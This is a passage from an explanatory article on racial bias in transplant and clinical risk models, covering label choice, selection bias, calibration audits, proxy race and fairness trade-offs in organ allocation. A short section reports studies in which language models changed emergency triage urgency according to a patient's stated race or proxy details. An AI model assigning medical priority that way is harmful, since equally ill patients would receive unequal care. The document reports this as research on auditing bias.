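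Past listing decisions are a worse label because they record a committee's judgement of the patient. A model that predicts them perfectly will reproduce that judgement, including the committee's prejudices.

### When one group has poorer records

A model with a good label can still make errors if an input is less informative for one group than for another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this problem using family history of colorectal cancer. Earlier studies had found that doctors document family history better for white patients. A Black patient whose record shows no family history may still have one, because the doctor never asked or the family never learned of a relative's diagnosis.

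The team used data on 77,836 adults in the American South, 69.1% of them Black. Black participants had slightly more colorectal cancer over ten years than white participants (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more said they didn't know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%). Reporting a family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among white participants, but with almost no difference among Black participants.

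A model without race has to use the same weight for family history for everyone. In this study, that weight corresponded to 26% higher odds, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. The team then fitted a second model that included race and let the weight for family history differ by race. In that model, family history was associated with 80% higher odds for white participants and 2% higher odds for Black participants. Among participants without a reported family history, the estimated odds were 38% higher for Black participants than for white participants.

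The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk, and the model with race was better calibrated for both groups. Adding race raised the Black share of participants in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could mean more screening for Black patients. The AUC for Black participants barely changed, from 0.608 to 0.611. The findings held when the team added education, income and insurance, so in this case social variables did not substitute for race.

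It is less clear how much of this is due to poor records. If family history were really as common among Black participants as among white ones, about 2.7% of the Black participants without a reported history would have an unreported one. If each of them had 80% higher odds of cancer, the average odds for the whole group would rise by about 2%, far less than 38%. Missing reports on that scale would also weaken the link between reported history and cancer only slightly, from 80% higher odds to about 76%. For that figure to fall to 2%, many of the reported histories would have to be wrong, or family history would have to matter less for Black participants for some other reason. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute and that the higher cancer rate probably has several causes, including access to screening. The case for including race in this model therefore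 depends more on the improvement in predictions than on the explanation for it.

Zink and colleagues also note that medical records can omit the illnesses of people with limited access to care. A transplant candidate who has rarely seen a doctor may have few diagnoses on file and look healthier than she is. The missing diagnoses move her up the list if the hospital ranks candidates by expected survival, and down if it ranks them by urgency.

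### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a hospital turns down the 52-year-old woman on dialysis, nobody will find out how long a transplanted kidney would have lasted her. Researchers know graft survival, the time that a transplanted organ keeps working, only for people who received an organ. Data on waiting-list deaths have a similar gap. Someone who dies before a centre lists them does not count as a waiting-list death, so a model that estimates urgency from waiting-list data leaves out people whom doctors referred too late or not at all.

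Selecting patients by social support can distort comparisons between groups. In a hypothetical group of 100 Black candidates for a kidney, half have strong support at home and would have a 10% risk of losing the kidney within five years. The other half have weak support and would have a 40% risk. A committee accepts all 50 candidates with strong support and ten of the others, and all 60 get a kidney. Nine of them lose it, or 15%, while the average risk for all 100 candidates was 25%.

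Suppose that 100 white candidates have the same mix of support and the same risks, but the committee accepts all of them. A quarter lose the kidney. If the records don't mention support, Black recipients will appear to have a natural advantage because the committee held them to a stricter standard. A model without race could attribute part of this advantage to zip codes where most residents are Black. If the centre later accepted the 40 Black candidates whom the committee rejected, the model would then underestimate their risk of losing the kidney. With a different pattern of selection, the error could go the other way.

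Researchers can't recover the missing outcomes, but they can sometimes work out how bad a model's errors might be among everyone it is meant for. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, propose a way to do this when they know only some of the factors that determined who got into the data. It has two steps:

- For factors whose distribution in the whole population is known, such as income, the method reweights the patients in the data. If people on low incomes make up half of all candidates but a quarter of recipients, each low-income recipient counts twice.
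- For the remaining factors, it assumes the worst. It takes each combination of inputs and outcome and uses the highest frequency at which that combination occurs for any value of the unknown factor.

In the example, suppose that a model predicts a 15% risk for every Black candidate, and measure its error by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. That is 0.85² = 0.7225 for someone who loses the kidney and 0.15² = 0.0225 for someone who keeps it. The average errors are:

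recipients: 0.15 × 0.7225 + 0.85 × 0.0225 = 0.128

all candidates: 0.25 × 0.7225 + 0.75 × 0.0225 = 0.198

upper bound: 0.40 × 0.7225 + 0.90 × 0.0225 = 0.309

The centre can calculate the first figure but not the second, because it doesn't know what share of all candidates had strong support. It can calculate the bound from data on its recipients alone. The bound is well above the true error because it combines the 40% loss rate of people with weak support and the 90% success rate of people with strong support, which can't both apply to everyone. Liu and colleagues report tighter bounds in tests on synthetic data, a national research cohort and hospital records.

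They did not test the method on transplants, where two of its assumptions look doubtful. The first is that selection has no remaining association with the outcome once researchers account for the factors behind it. But a committee that meets a candidate may react to frailty or confusion that nobody writes down. The second is that every kind of patient had some chance of selection. The 0.309 can be calculated only because ten recipients had weak support, and a centre that had rejected everyone like them could not calculate it.

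## How is a model with no race input tested for racial bias?

An auditor who has each patient's prediction, outcome and race can run most tests for racial bias without knowing how the model works. Most of these tests treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so they would have missed the bias in the algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness.

The invented clinic from the insurance example had 70 Black and 130 white transplant patients. Its model uses insurance alone to predict the risk of losing the kidney. It underestimates that risk for every Black patient and overestimates it for every white patient. The table shows what an auditor would find if there were no chance variation.

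| Test | Question | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Do patients who lose the kidney tend to have higher predictions than those who keep it? | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Brier score | How far are the predictions from the outcomes? | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Calibration intercept | Are the predictions too low (above 0) or too high (below 0)? | +0.27 | −0.18 |
| Calibration slope | Are the differences between patients exaggerated (below 1) or understated (above 1)? | 0.42 | 0.61 |
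| Mean residual | How large is the average error, as a share of patients? | +0.035 | −0.019 |

### Ranking and overall error

Here each pair in the AUC has one patient who lost the kidney and one who kept it, rather than one Black and one white patient. The C-index extends this to survival times by checking whether the model predicted a worse outcome for the patient whose kidney failed sooner.

Insurance is a weak predictor, so both AUCs are close to 0.5. The model underestimates Black patients' risk, but the AUCs don't measure this because they depend only on the order of the predictions. If the clinic halved the prediction for every Black patient, the AUC among Black patients would still be 0.51.

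A difference in AUC between groups doesn't prove that a model is biased. If everyone in a group had the same risk, the AUC would be 0.5 even if every predicted risk were correct. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, because even the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups that differ in their health and living conditions. They suggest reweighting patients so that the groups are comparable, and testing whether race still helps predict the outcome among patients with the same inputs or the same score.

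The Brier score is the average squared difference between the outcome y (1 if the kidney fails, 0 if it doesn't) and the predicted risk p:

Brier score = average of (y − p)²

The model's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.145 for Black patients and 0.096 for white patients. Almost all of this gap would remain if the model predicted every patient's risk correctly, because the scores would then be 0.144 and 0.096. For a patient with true risk r and predicted risk p, the expected score is r(1 − r) + (r − p)². Only the second term comes from the model's error. The first comes from chance, and it grows as the true risk approaches 50%.

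### Calibration by group

The calibration intercept and slope come from a regression of the outcome on the prediction:

log odds of the outcome = α + β × log odds of p

To estimate the intercept α, analysts usually fix β at 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that a positive intercept means the predicted probabilities are too low on average. The intercept of 0.27 for Black patients means their odds of losing the kidney are about 1.3 times what the model predicts.

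The slope is the estimate of β when it is free to vary. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out. (The guide's overview table has this the other way round, but its advice to multiply the log odds by the slope only works with this reading.)

Across all 200 patients in the clinic, the slope is exactly 1 because the predictions are right on average for each type of insurance. Within each race, it is well below 1 because the model puts publicly insured patients 3.8 points above privately insured ones, while the real difference between patients of the same race is 2 points. The other 1.8 points come from a difference between races that the model attributes to insurance. In real data, a low slope in one group could also mean that an input is less informative for that group, as with family history of cancer.

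Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, tested calibration at UC Davis Health in California. Its model estimates who will need emergency care or an unplanned hospital stay in the next 12 months, so that care managers can contact them. The model has 31 inputs, and the paper doesn't say whether race is one of them. The team analysed 114,311 patients with a regression that let the intercept and slope differ by group:

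log odds of the outcome = α + β × log odds of p + γG + δG × log odds of p

G is 1 for patients in the group being tested and 0 for white patients. If γ is not zero, the groups have different intercepts, and if δ is not zero, they have different slopes. For hospital stays, γ was 0.129 for African American patients and 0.133 for Hispanic patients. At a predicted risk of 50%, where the log odds are zero, both groups' odds of a hospital stay were about 14% higher than those of white patients with the same prediction. A similar comparison by neighbourhood gave 0.178, or about 19% higher odds, for people in the least healthy quarter of areas compared with the healthiest.

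The developers had trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without an unplanned hospital stay, although only 4.6% of patients had one, so its predictions were far too high for everyone. Gupta and colleagues describe the model as slightly better calibrated for African American and Hispanic patients because it overestimated their risk by less. But if the hospital ranks patients by risk, the smaller overestimate moves these patients down the list, whereas an equal overestimate for everyone wouldn't change the order.

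By contrast, sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, was highest for Black patients. Among patients who went on to have an unplanned stay, the model flagged 51% of Black patients, 39% of white patients and 35% of Hispanic patients at the hospital's threshold. Black patients had such stays twice as often as white patients (8.9% against 4.4%), so more of them scored above the threshold. An auditor who looked only at sensitivity would have concluded that the model favoured Black patients over white patients.

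### Average errors

The mean residual is the simplest check on whether a group's predictions are too high or too low:

mean residual = average of (y − p) over the group

In the clinic, we expect 12.2 of the 70 Black patients to lose the kidney, but the model's predictions add up to 9.74, a difference of 2.46, or +0.035 per patient. For the 130 white patients, we expect 14 losses and the predictions add up to 16.46, a difference of −2.46, or −0.019 per patient.

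The auditor can also regress the residuals on race. The coefficient is the difference between the two groups' mean residuals, 0.054, and the regression provides a margin of error for it. If the auditor adds insurance to the regression, the coefficient on race becomes 0.060, the full effect of race in the clinic. The coefficient on insurance is −0.018, which cancels the extra weight the model gave insurance because it is correlated with race.

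van de Klundert, de Vries and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation*, calculated average errors for American kidney transplants carried out between 2011 and 2013. They predicted whether the graft would survive for five years, without counting a patient's death as a graft failure. They compared a Cox model (the standard regression for survival times), a single decision tree and a random forest, which averages many trees. Each cell below gives the results in that order.

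| Recipients | Brier score | Mean signed error | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.239, 0.240, 0.238 | −0.068, −0.066, −0.073 | 0.585, 0.564, 0.567 |
| White | 0.215, 0.221, 0.219 | −0.040, −0.042, −0.034 | 0.616, 0.610, 0.629 |
| Hispanic | 0.210, 0.208, 0.204 | +0.017, +0.022, +0.022 | 0.647, 0.645, 0.650 |
| Asian | 0.202, 0.207, 0.200 | +0.057, +0.065, +0.065 | 0.629, 0.613, 0.631 |

The error is still the observed outcome minus the predicted one, but the outcome here is survival, whereas in the invented clinic it was loss of the kidney. A negative error therefore means that the model overestimated survival, and an error of −0.068 for survival is the same as +0.068 for graft loss. All three models underestimated Black recipients' risk, as the clinic's model did, and underestimated white recipients' risk by less.

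The study is an imperfect test of models without race because its inputs included the predictors behind KDPI, which rates donor kidneys, and EPTS, which rates recipients. EPTS doesn't use race, but KDPI did at the time. According to the review *The APOL1 gene and kidney transplantation*, the donor formula associated a Black donor with a 20% higher risk of graft loss. So the study's inputs probably included the donor's race but not the recipient's.

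van de Klundert and colleagues attribute the higher Brier score for Black recipients to the overestimated survival. That can't be the main reason on its own. Overestimating everyone's survival by 6.8 points adds 0.068², or about 0.005, to the Brier score, and the equivalent for white recipients is about 0.002. The gap between the two groups in the Cox model was 0.024. The rest could come from errors in both directions that partly cancel in the average, or from outcomes that are harder to predict.

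The team then simulated a policy of giving each kidney to the compatible patient with the longest predicted graft survival. With the Cox model, 68.8% of Black candidates received a transplant, compared with 63.0% of white and 56.3% of Asian candidates. The model had overestimated graft survival for Black patients, which moved them up the list. The random forest had similar average errors, but with it only 58.6% of Black candidates received a transplant, compared with 70.0% of white candidates. The policy favors patients with the highest predictions, so the average error for a whole group is a poor guide to who gets a kidney.

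### Better proxies, smaller residuals

In the invented clinic, the mean residual for Black patients has a simple formula:

mean residual for Black patients = c × (1 − q)

Here c, the extra risk associated with being Black among patients with the same insurance, is 0.06. To get q, we average the probability of being Black implied by each Black patient's inputs. Fifty of the Black patients have public insurance, which implies a 50% probability, and 20 have private insurance, which implies 20%. So q is 0.41, and the mean residual is 0.06 × (1 − 0.41) = 0.035.

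Suppose the clinic adds zip codes, occupations and other details that have no effect of their own on graft loss but raise q to 0.90. The mean residual for Black patients falls to 0.006, while the gap between the average predictions for Black and white patients grows from 1.3 to about 5.7 percentage points. The model relies much more on racial information, and its predictions are more accurate for both groups. If the inputs revealed race perfectly, the residuals would be zero and the model would make the same predictions as one with a race coefficient.

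Small residuals show that a model is accurate on average for each racial group, but the model may still use proxies for race. The residuals may be small because those proxies track race closely.

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves a more general version of this. It defines the calibration gap as the average distance between a patient's prediction and the actual rate among patients of the same group with the same prediction. With squared error, the gap is at most 4√E, where E is the model's extra error compared with the best possible model that knows race. In the clinic, E is c² multiplied by the average of s(1 − s), where s is the share of Black patients among people with the same insurance. This gives 0.0036 × 0.205, or about 0.0007, so the limit is 0.11, well above the actual gap of 0.025. The limit shrinks towards zero as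 the inputs predict race better, because s approaches 0 or 1 for every patient.

Liu and colleagues also tested this on census data for 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000. Leaving out race or gender made calibration within groups only slightly worse. They conclude that ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups if there is enough data, the model is flexible enough and the other inputs roughly predict group membership. A good calibration result should therefore do little to reassure someone who is worried about the results of ordinary training.

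### Refitting the model

An auditor can also refit the model with race added, which in the clinic lowers the weight on insurance from 0.038 to 0.020. Removing insurance instead leaves the model with no inputs, so it predicts 13.1% for everyone. It then uses no racial information, but the mean residual for Black patients rises from 0.035 to 0.043. An auditor who removes a suspect variable therefore needs to report how both the predictions and the errors changed.

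Licoppe and colleagues fitted emergency admission models with and without race. The models had almost identical AUCs, but their sensitivity differed. Adding race reduced the share of admissions that the model identified from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients. For white patients, the share rose slightly, from 64.7% to 65.4%. Overall accuracy for Black patients hardly changed because, on the study's figures, the model with race missed about 730 more of their admissions but produced about 770 fewer false alarms. Race also ranked as only modestly important among the inputs, so the effect would have been easy to overlook.

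Licoppe and colleagues warn that a model with race could lead to more missed or delayed admissions. Whether it would depends on why Black patients were admitted less often. The hospital admitted patients in 28.6% of visits by Black patients and 43.4% of visits by white patients, and a model with race as an input will learn that difference. The versions with and without race were both generally well calibrated in every group. If Black patients needed admission less often, for instance because more of them came with minor complaints, the lower predictions could be correct. If doctors turned away Black patients who needed admission, the model would repeat the mistake. Refitting shows how much race changes the predictions, but it can't show which explanation is right.

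The result also depends on the racial mix of patients. When the team resampled the data so that each racial group had the same number of patients, adding race lowered the average prediction for Black patients by 1.5 percentage points, about half as much as in the original data.

### Changing one detail

Auditors can also change one detail of a patient's record and run the model again. Because the model has no race input, they have to change something that might stand in for race. In the clinic, switching a patient from public to private insurance lowers the predicted risk from 15.0% to 11.2%. This shows how much insurance affects the prediction, but not how much of that effect comes from insurance standing in for race.

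Language models are well suited to this test because the auditor only has to rewrite a sentence. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) gave descriptions of emergency patients to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked for a score on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Zhang tested 32 details that supposedly should not affect urgency, including insurance, missed appointments and how the patient arrived, and wrote a favourable and an unfavourable version of each. For about three-quarters of the details, the two versions produced significantly different scores on average. Some details moved the score in the same direction in both versions, as if mentioning the subject was enough to change it.

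The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency. Among equally urgent cases in the hospital's records, white patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance. Zhang infers that the model could give white patients priority over equally ill Black patients. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the resulting racial gap.

The wording also makes some results hard to interpret. The ambulance sentence added that the patient had struggled to find transport, while the alternative described someone who recognised their symptoms promptly and came by car. The uninsured sentence added that the patient had delayed care because of cost, which could matter medically. The prompt always stated the patient's race, so the model did not have to infer it.

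Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, changed only the stated race in 120 real emergency cases. They gave each version to teams of five copies of a language model, which discussed the case before deciding. They tried five models, each with four ways of organising the discussion. In all 20 set-ups, the Black version of a patient received more urgent triage on average than the white version. The average gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level, because most decisions did not change. When the models answered individually, changing the race altered the urgency in 6% to 11% of cases.

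For each of the five models, the average error against the urgency level recorded at the hospital differed by no more than 0.034 of a level between the two versions. An audit of accuracy by group would have missed an effect that was obvious when the researchers compared two versions of the same patient.

Wang and colleagues also removed all mention of race from the material used for the final decision, but the gap barely changed. The models had already seen the patient's race in earlier rounds, and it had influenced the triage levels and test orders they passed on, which then acted as proxies for race. When the researchers gave every model a record without race from the start, the gap necessarily disappeared because the two versions were then identical.

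Stating race moved Black patients up the queue, while the ambulance effect would tend to move them down. Deleting race from a hospital's records would remove the first effect but leave the ambulance effect in place.

### Small groups, broad categories and guessed race

All of these tests are less reliable for small groups. With 70 Black patients, the standard error of the clinic's mean residual would be about 0.045, larger than the 0.035 the auditor is looking for. The clinic would need roughly 900 Black patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a mean residual of 0.035. At UC Davis, only eight of the 415 American Indian and Alaska Native patients had an emergency visit. The model identified six of them, a sensitivity of 75%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 97%.

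Calibration slopes need a lot of data too. *External validation of the international IgA nephropathy prediction tool* tested a kidney disease formula on Thai patients, with and without race. The slopes of 1.05 and 1.01 were close to the ideal of 1, but both intervals ran from about 0.5 to 1.7. A model that greatly exaggerated the differences between patients could have produced these results. A small study that finds no significant racial difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

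Auditors often merge small groups to get larger samples, which can hide errors. If a model's predictions are 3 points too low for one group and 3 points too high for another of the same size, the combined average error is zero. The emergency department data had 33 entries for race and ethnicity. Licoppe and colleagues reduced these to five, mostly by using the first word of each entry, so Cape Verdean patients counted simply as Black. They cite earlier research on the same hospital's data, which found that models can appear fair across broad categories while performing unequally within them.

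An audit may leave out patients with missing information. Gupta and colleagues excluded 31,470 people, or 21.6% of their original data, because they lacked a risk score or their gender, race or neighbourhood was not recorded. Race was missing for 9.7%. The team found no substantive differences between the patients it kept and those it excluded, but it could not check calibration by race for people whose race it didn't know. A similar problem arises when the data include only patients whom a committee selected. Pfohl and colleagues show that the test results can then be wrong for the wider population unless the auditor knows how the selection worked.

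If a data set has no race field, auditors sometimes guess race from people's names and addresses. The usual method combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. A newer version also uses first names. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested the newer version on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people report their race when they register. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black, but it labelled nearly a third of all Black voters white.

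When race is mislabelled, the average result for people labelled Black includes results from people who aren't Black. Suppose the clinic's auditor guessed race and mixed up Black and white patients at the North Carolina rates, with errors unrelated to insurance or risk. About 47 of the 70 Black patients and 9 of the 130 white patients would be labelled Black. The difference in mean residuals would shrink from 0.054 to 0.037, so the auditor would miss about a third of the bias.

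In practice, errors in guessing race depend partly on where people live. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their zip code, age and gender. Using reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Random errors that only mixed the groups would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but with guessed race it was $3.42. The method tends to assign people to the largest group in their neighbourhood, so it often labels Black people in mostly white areas as white, and white people in mostly Black areas as Black. Since premiums also vary by neighbourhood, these errors can exaggerate the difference between groups. For Asian and Hispanic voters, using guessed race slightly reduced the gap.

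Auditing a model by guessing patients' race using their addresses is a particular concern when the model itself uses a zip code or an area-level index, because the guess and the prediction would both depend on the address. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such audits as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They point to an alternative in which a trusted third party holds people's reported race and runs the tests without disclosing it to the company that made the model.

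## What do calibration and equal opportunity demand when organs are scarce?

An audit reports several measures of a model's performance for each racial group, and the model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Someone has to decide which measure matters most, and in transplantation that choice affects who gets an organ.

### Four definitions

G is a patient's group, and S is the model's predicted chance of an outcome, such as a kidney still working after five years. Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and D is 1 if the patient gets an organ and 0 if not. P(Y = 1 | S = 0.8) is the share of patients with a score of 0.8 who have the outcome.

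Calibration within groups means that a score stands for the same chance in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and group g

If 80% of the white patients with a score of 0.8 have the outcome, so do 80% of the Black patients with that score.

The other three definitions are about decisions. Demographic parity means that the same share of each group gets an organ:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

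Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to this on two grounds. A lender could choose good borrowers in one group and choose carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched. And if repayment is more common in one group, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor of who will repay. They propose equal opportunity instead, which compares only the people who would have the good outcome:

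P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would not repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

A perfect predictor satisfies both.

### Nine hundred organs

Take two invented groups of 1,000 transplant candidates. A calibrated model gives each candidate a chance of success of either 0.8 or 0.4.

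| Group | Candidates at 0.8 | Candidates at 0.4 | Successes if everyone had a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 480 + 160 = 640 |
| B | 300 | 700 | 240 + 280 = 520 |

There are 900 organs, exactly enough for everyone at 0.8. If they all go to these candidates, 720 transplants succeed. In group A, 480 of the 640 people for whom a transplant would succeed get one, or 75%. In group B, 240 of 520 do, or 46%.

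To equalize these rates, the system has to take organs from group A candidates at 0.8 and give them to group B candidates at 0.4. After x swaps, the rates are equal when:

(480 − 0.8x) / 640 = (240 + 0.4x) / 520

This gives x of about 143 and a rate of 57% in both groups. Each swap reduces the number of successes by 0.4 on average, so the total falls from 720 to about 663. The table compares this result with the best the system could achieve under the other two rules.

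| Rule | Organs to A | Organs to B | Would-be successes reached in A | Would-be successes reached in B | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance first | 600 | 300 | 75% | 46% | 720 |
| Equal opportunity | 457 | 443 | 57% | 57% | 663 |
| Demographic parity | 450 | 450 | 56% | 58% | 660 |
| Equalized odds | 466 | 434 | 56% | 56% | 655 |

Equal opportunity and demographic parity produce almost the same allocation here because the groups' overall success rates, 64% and 52%, are not far apart. Equalized odds produces a stranger one because it also requires that candidates whose transplants would fail receive organs at the same rate in both groups. Under equal opportunity, those rates are 25% in group A and 30% in group B. The most efficient way to close that gap is to choose worse candidates in group A. About 30 organs go to group A candidates with a 0.4 chance of success,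 while 163 group A candidates with a 0.8 chance go without.

All four rules use the same calibrated scores and differ only in their cut-offs. The last three rules need a different cut-off for each group, so whoever runs the system has to know each candidate's group when an organ arrives.

### Why the definitions conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. The last two are versions of equalized odds for scores instead of decisions.

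The core of the argument takes a few lines. Write m for the share of a group that has the outcome, u for the average score of the people who have it, and v for the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals m:

mu + (1 − m)v = m

which rearranges to:

v = (1 − u) × m / (1 − m)

If u and v are the same in both groups but m differs, the equation can hold in both groups only if u is 1 and v is 0, which means the model predicts every outcome perfectly. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if m is the same in both groups. In the example, m is 0.64 in group A and 0.52 in group B. The average score of people whose transplant would work (u) is 0.70 in group A and 0.58 in group B, and the average score of people whose transplant would fail (v) is 0.53 in group A and 0.45 in group B.

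Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the outcome rates are nearly equal. The result applies to a committee's estimates as much as to an algorithm's. It holds whether or not race is an input, so removing race from a model, or every proxy for it, doesn't resolve the conflict between the conditions.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. It uses the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of selected people who turn out to have the outcome. In the transplant example, the formula is:

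share of would-be failures selected = m / (1 − m) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × share of would-be successes selected

When the organs go to everyone at 0.8, the PPV is 0.8 in both groups. For group A, the right-hand side is 0.64/0.36 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.75, or 0.33. For group B, it is 0.52/0.48 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.46, or about 0.125. If the groups have the same PPV but different m, the two shares can't both match across groups.

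Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The tool's developer defended it by saying, correctly, that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. The news organisation ProPublica objected, also correctly, that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high score.

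Equal opportunity is still possible under both results. The 57% rule achieves it with calibrated scores, but requires separate cut-offs and produces 57 fewer successes. The results do imply that a hospital that ranks everybody on one accurate score should expect unequal opportunity whenever groups differ in their prospects.

### Organs are not loans

Hardt and colleagues recommend equal opportunity partly because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker. A bank that predicts badly for one group has to accept more bad loans, which gives it a reason to collect better data. A transplant system can't take on that burden, so in the example it falls on 143 people in group A, who had nothing to do with the quality of the model.

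Transplantation also differs from most medical decisions, where one patient's treatment doesn't depend on another's. Coots and colleagues explain that for decisions like cancer screening, doctors can set the cut-off where the expected benefits equal the costs, so a person just below it loses almost nothing by being turned down. For organs, the supply determines the cut-off, and a person just below it may die. In 2021, the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years, and more than half of the people on the list were likely to die or drop off it before receiving one.

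The gap between groups therefore depends on the supply of organs as well as on the model. With 600 organs shared at random among the candidates at 0.8, the rates in the example would be 50% for group A and 31% for group B. With 1,500 organs, they would be 89% and 76%. An audit could therefore find a narrower gap even if the only change was that more people had donated.

In *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US organ allocation, Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue that a single score will struggle to both predict accurately and correct inequities. They would keep the prediction accurate and address equity elsewhere in the allocation rules. Coots and colleagues take a similar view of kidneys. They write that policymakers may want some degree of parity, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker white one, but that policymakers should say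 so openly rather than achieve it through an inaccurate estimate of kidney function. Being open lets everyone see the policy's tradeoffs, but it also makes the policy easier to attack.

### Which outcome counts?

Equal opportunity requires a "positive" outcome, and in lending there is an obvious one. In transplantation there are at least three. Imagine three people waiting for a kidney:

- The first would live six months without a transplant and five years with one.
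- The second would live six years without and 14 with.
- The third would live 12 years without and 18 with.

The first is the most urgent, the third would live longest after the transplant, and the second would gain the most years.

The US systems answer this differently for each organ. The table follows Dale and colleagues' account from 2024.

| Organ | What the system favours | People whom equal opportunity would compare |
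|---|---|---|
| Liver | Risk of death without a transplant | Those who would soon die without a liver |
| Kidney | Waiting time, plus long expected survival for the best fifth of kidneys | For the best kidneys, those who would live long with one |
| Lung | A mixture of urgency, survival after transplant and other factors | Depends on how the factors are weighted |
| Heart | Urgency, judged mainly by the treatment a patient is on | Those in most danger, if treatment is a good guide to danger |

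The liver score can rank a patient first who is likely to do worse after the operation than the next person on the list. The kidney system uses the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score to avoid this for the best kidneys. For lungs, the score introduced in the US in 2005 took expected survival in the year after a transplant and subtracted twice the expected survival in a year without one, so urgency counted double. Its 2023 replacement uses a five-year horizon. Survival without a transplant and survival after it each count for 25%, as does access for patients such as children and past organ donors. Biological disadvantages such as a rare blood type count for 15%, and transport practicalities for the remaining 10%.

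The highest of the six priority tiers for heart transplants includes patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. After the US adopted these tiers in 2018, doctors used ECMO and other temporary devices significantly more. Dale and colleagues suggest this was partly because the devices moved patients up the list. An equal opportunity test that used the tier as the measure of need would be measuring doctors' treatment decisions, and would miss a patient who was just as ill but whose hospital did not use ECMO.

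Equalizing one outcome can make another unequal. In the example with 900 organs, suppose the candidates at 0.4 are also the urgent ones, who would die within months without a transplant. If the organs go to everyone at 0.8, no urgent patient in either group gets one. This technically satisfies equal opportunity for urgent patients, because the transplant rate is 0% in both groups. The 143 swaps that equalize the success rates then give organs to 20% of the urgent patients in group B and still none in group A.

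The three outcomes also differ in how directly they can be observed. Years gained is the difference between a person's survival with a transplant and without one, and no one can observe both for the same person. If organs are allocated by years gained, there is no direct way to test whether the system offers equal opportunity. Any test has to rely on a model's estimates, which may themselves be biased.

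The aims may conflict less in practice than in theory. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) simulated policies for allocating donor hearts. An idealised policy with perfect foresight, which maximised the years of life gained, also had the lowest death rate on the waiting list. But patients with blood type O had the lowest transplant rates and the highest risk of death under every policy, partly because fewer donor hearts are compatible with them.

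### What recent studies chose

*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) draws on the philosopher John Rawls in choosing a form of equalized odds for allocating medical resources. Rawls held that people should have equal chances to succeed regardless of background. In medicine, this means that people with similar needs should have an equal chance of being identified by a model.

Rawls also thought that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. This is closer to max-min, a rule that makes the result for the worst-off group as good as possible. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) recommends max-min for future work because its own objective may not be fair to every ethnic group. If the result is the number of successful transplants per candidate, max-min would give 400 of the 900 organs to group A and 500 to group B. Each group would have 320 successes,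 for a total of 640.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a study of homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the number of places was similarly fixed. The study used equal opportunity to judge models that picked the 100 people most in need. Among people who later became homeless, the models picked a larger share of Black people than of white people, with ratios of 1.34 and 1.14. The study counted this as a success because Black residents were 14% of the county's population but 60% of those who became homeless. It therefore treated equal opportunity as a minimum for the disadvantaged group and did not require the shares to be equal.

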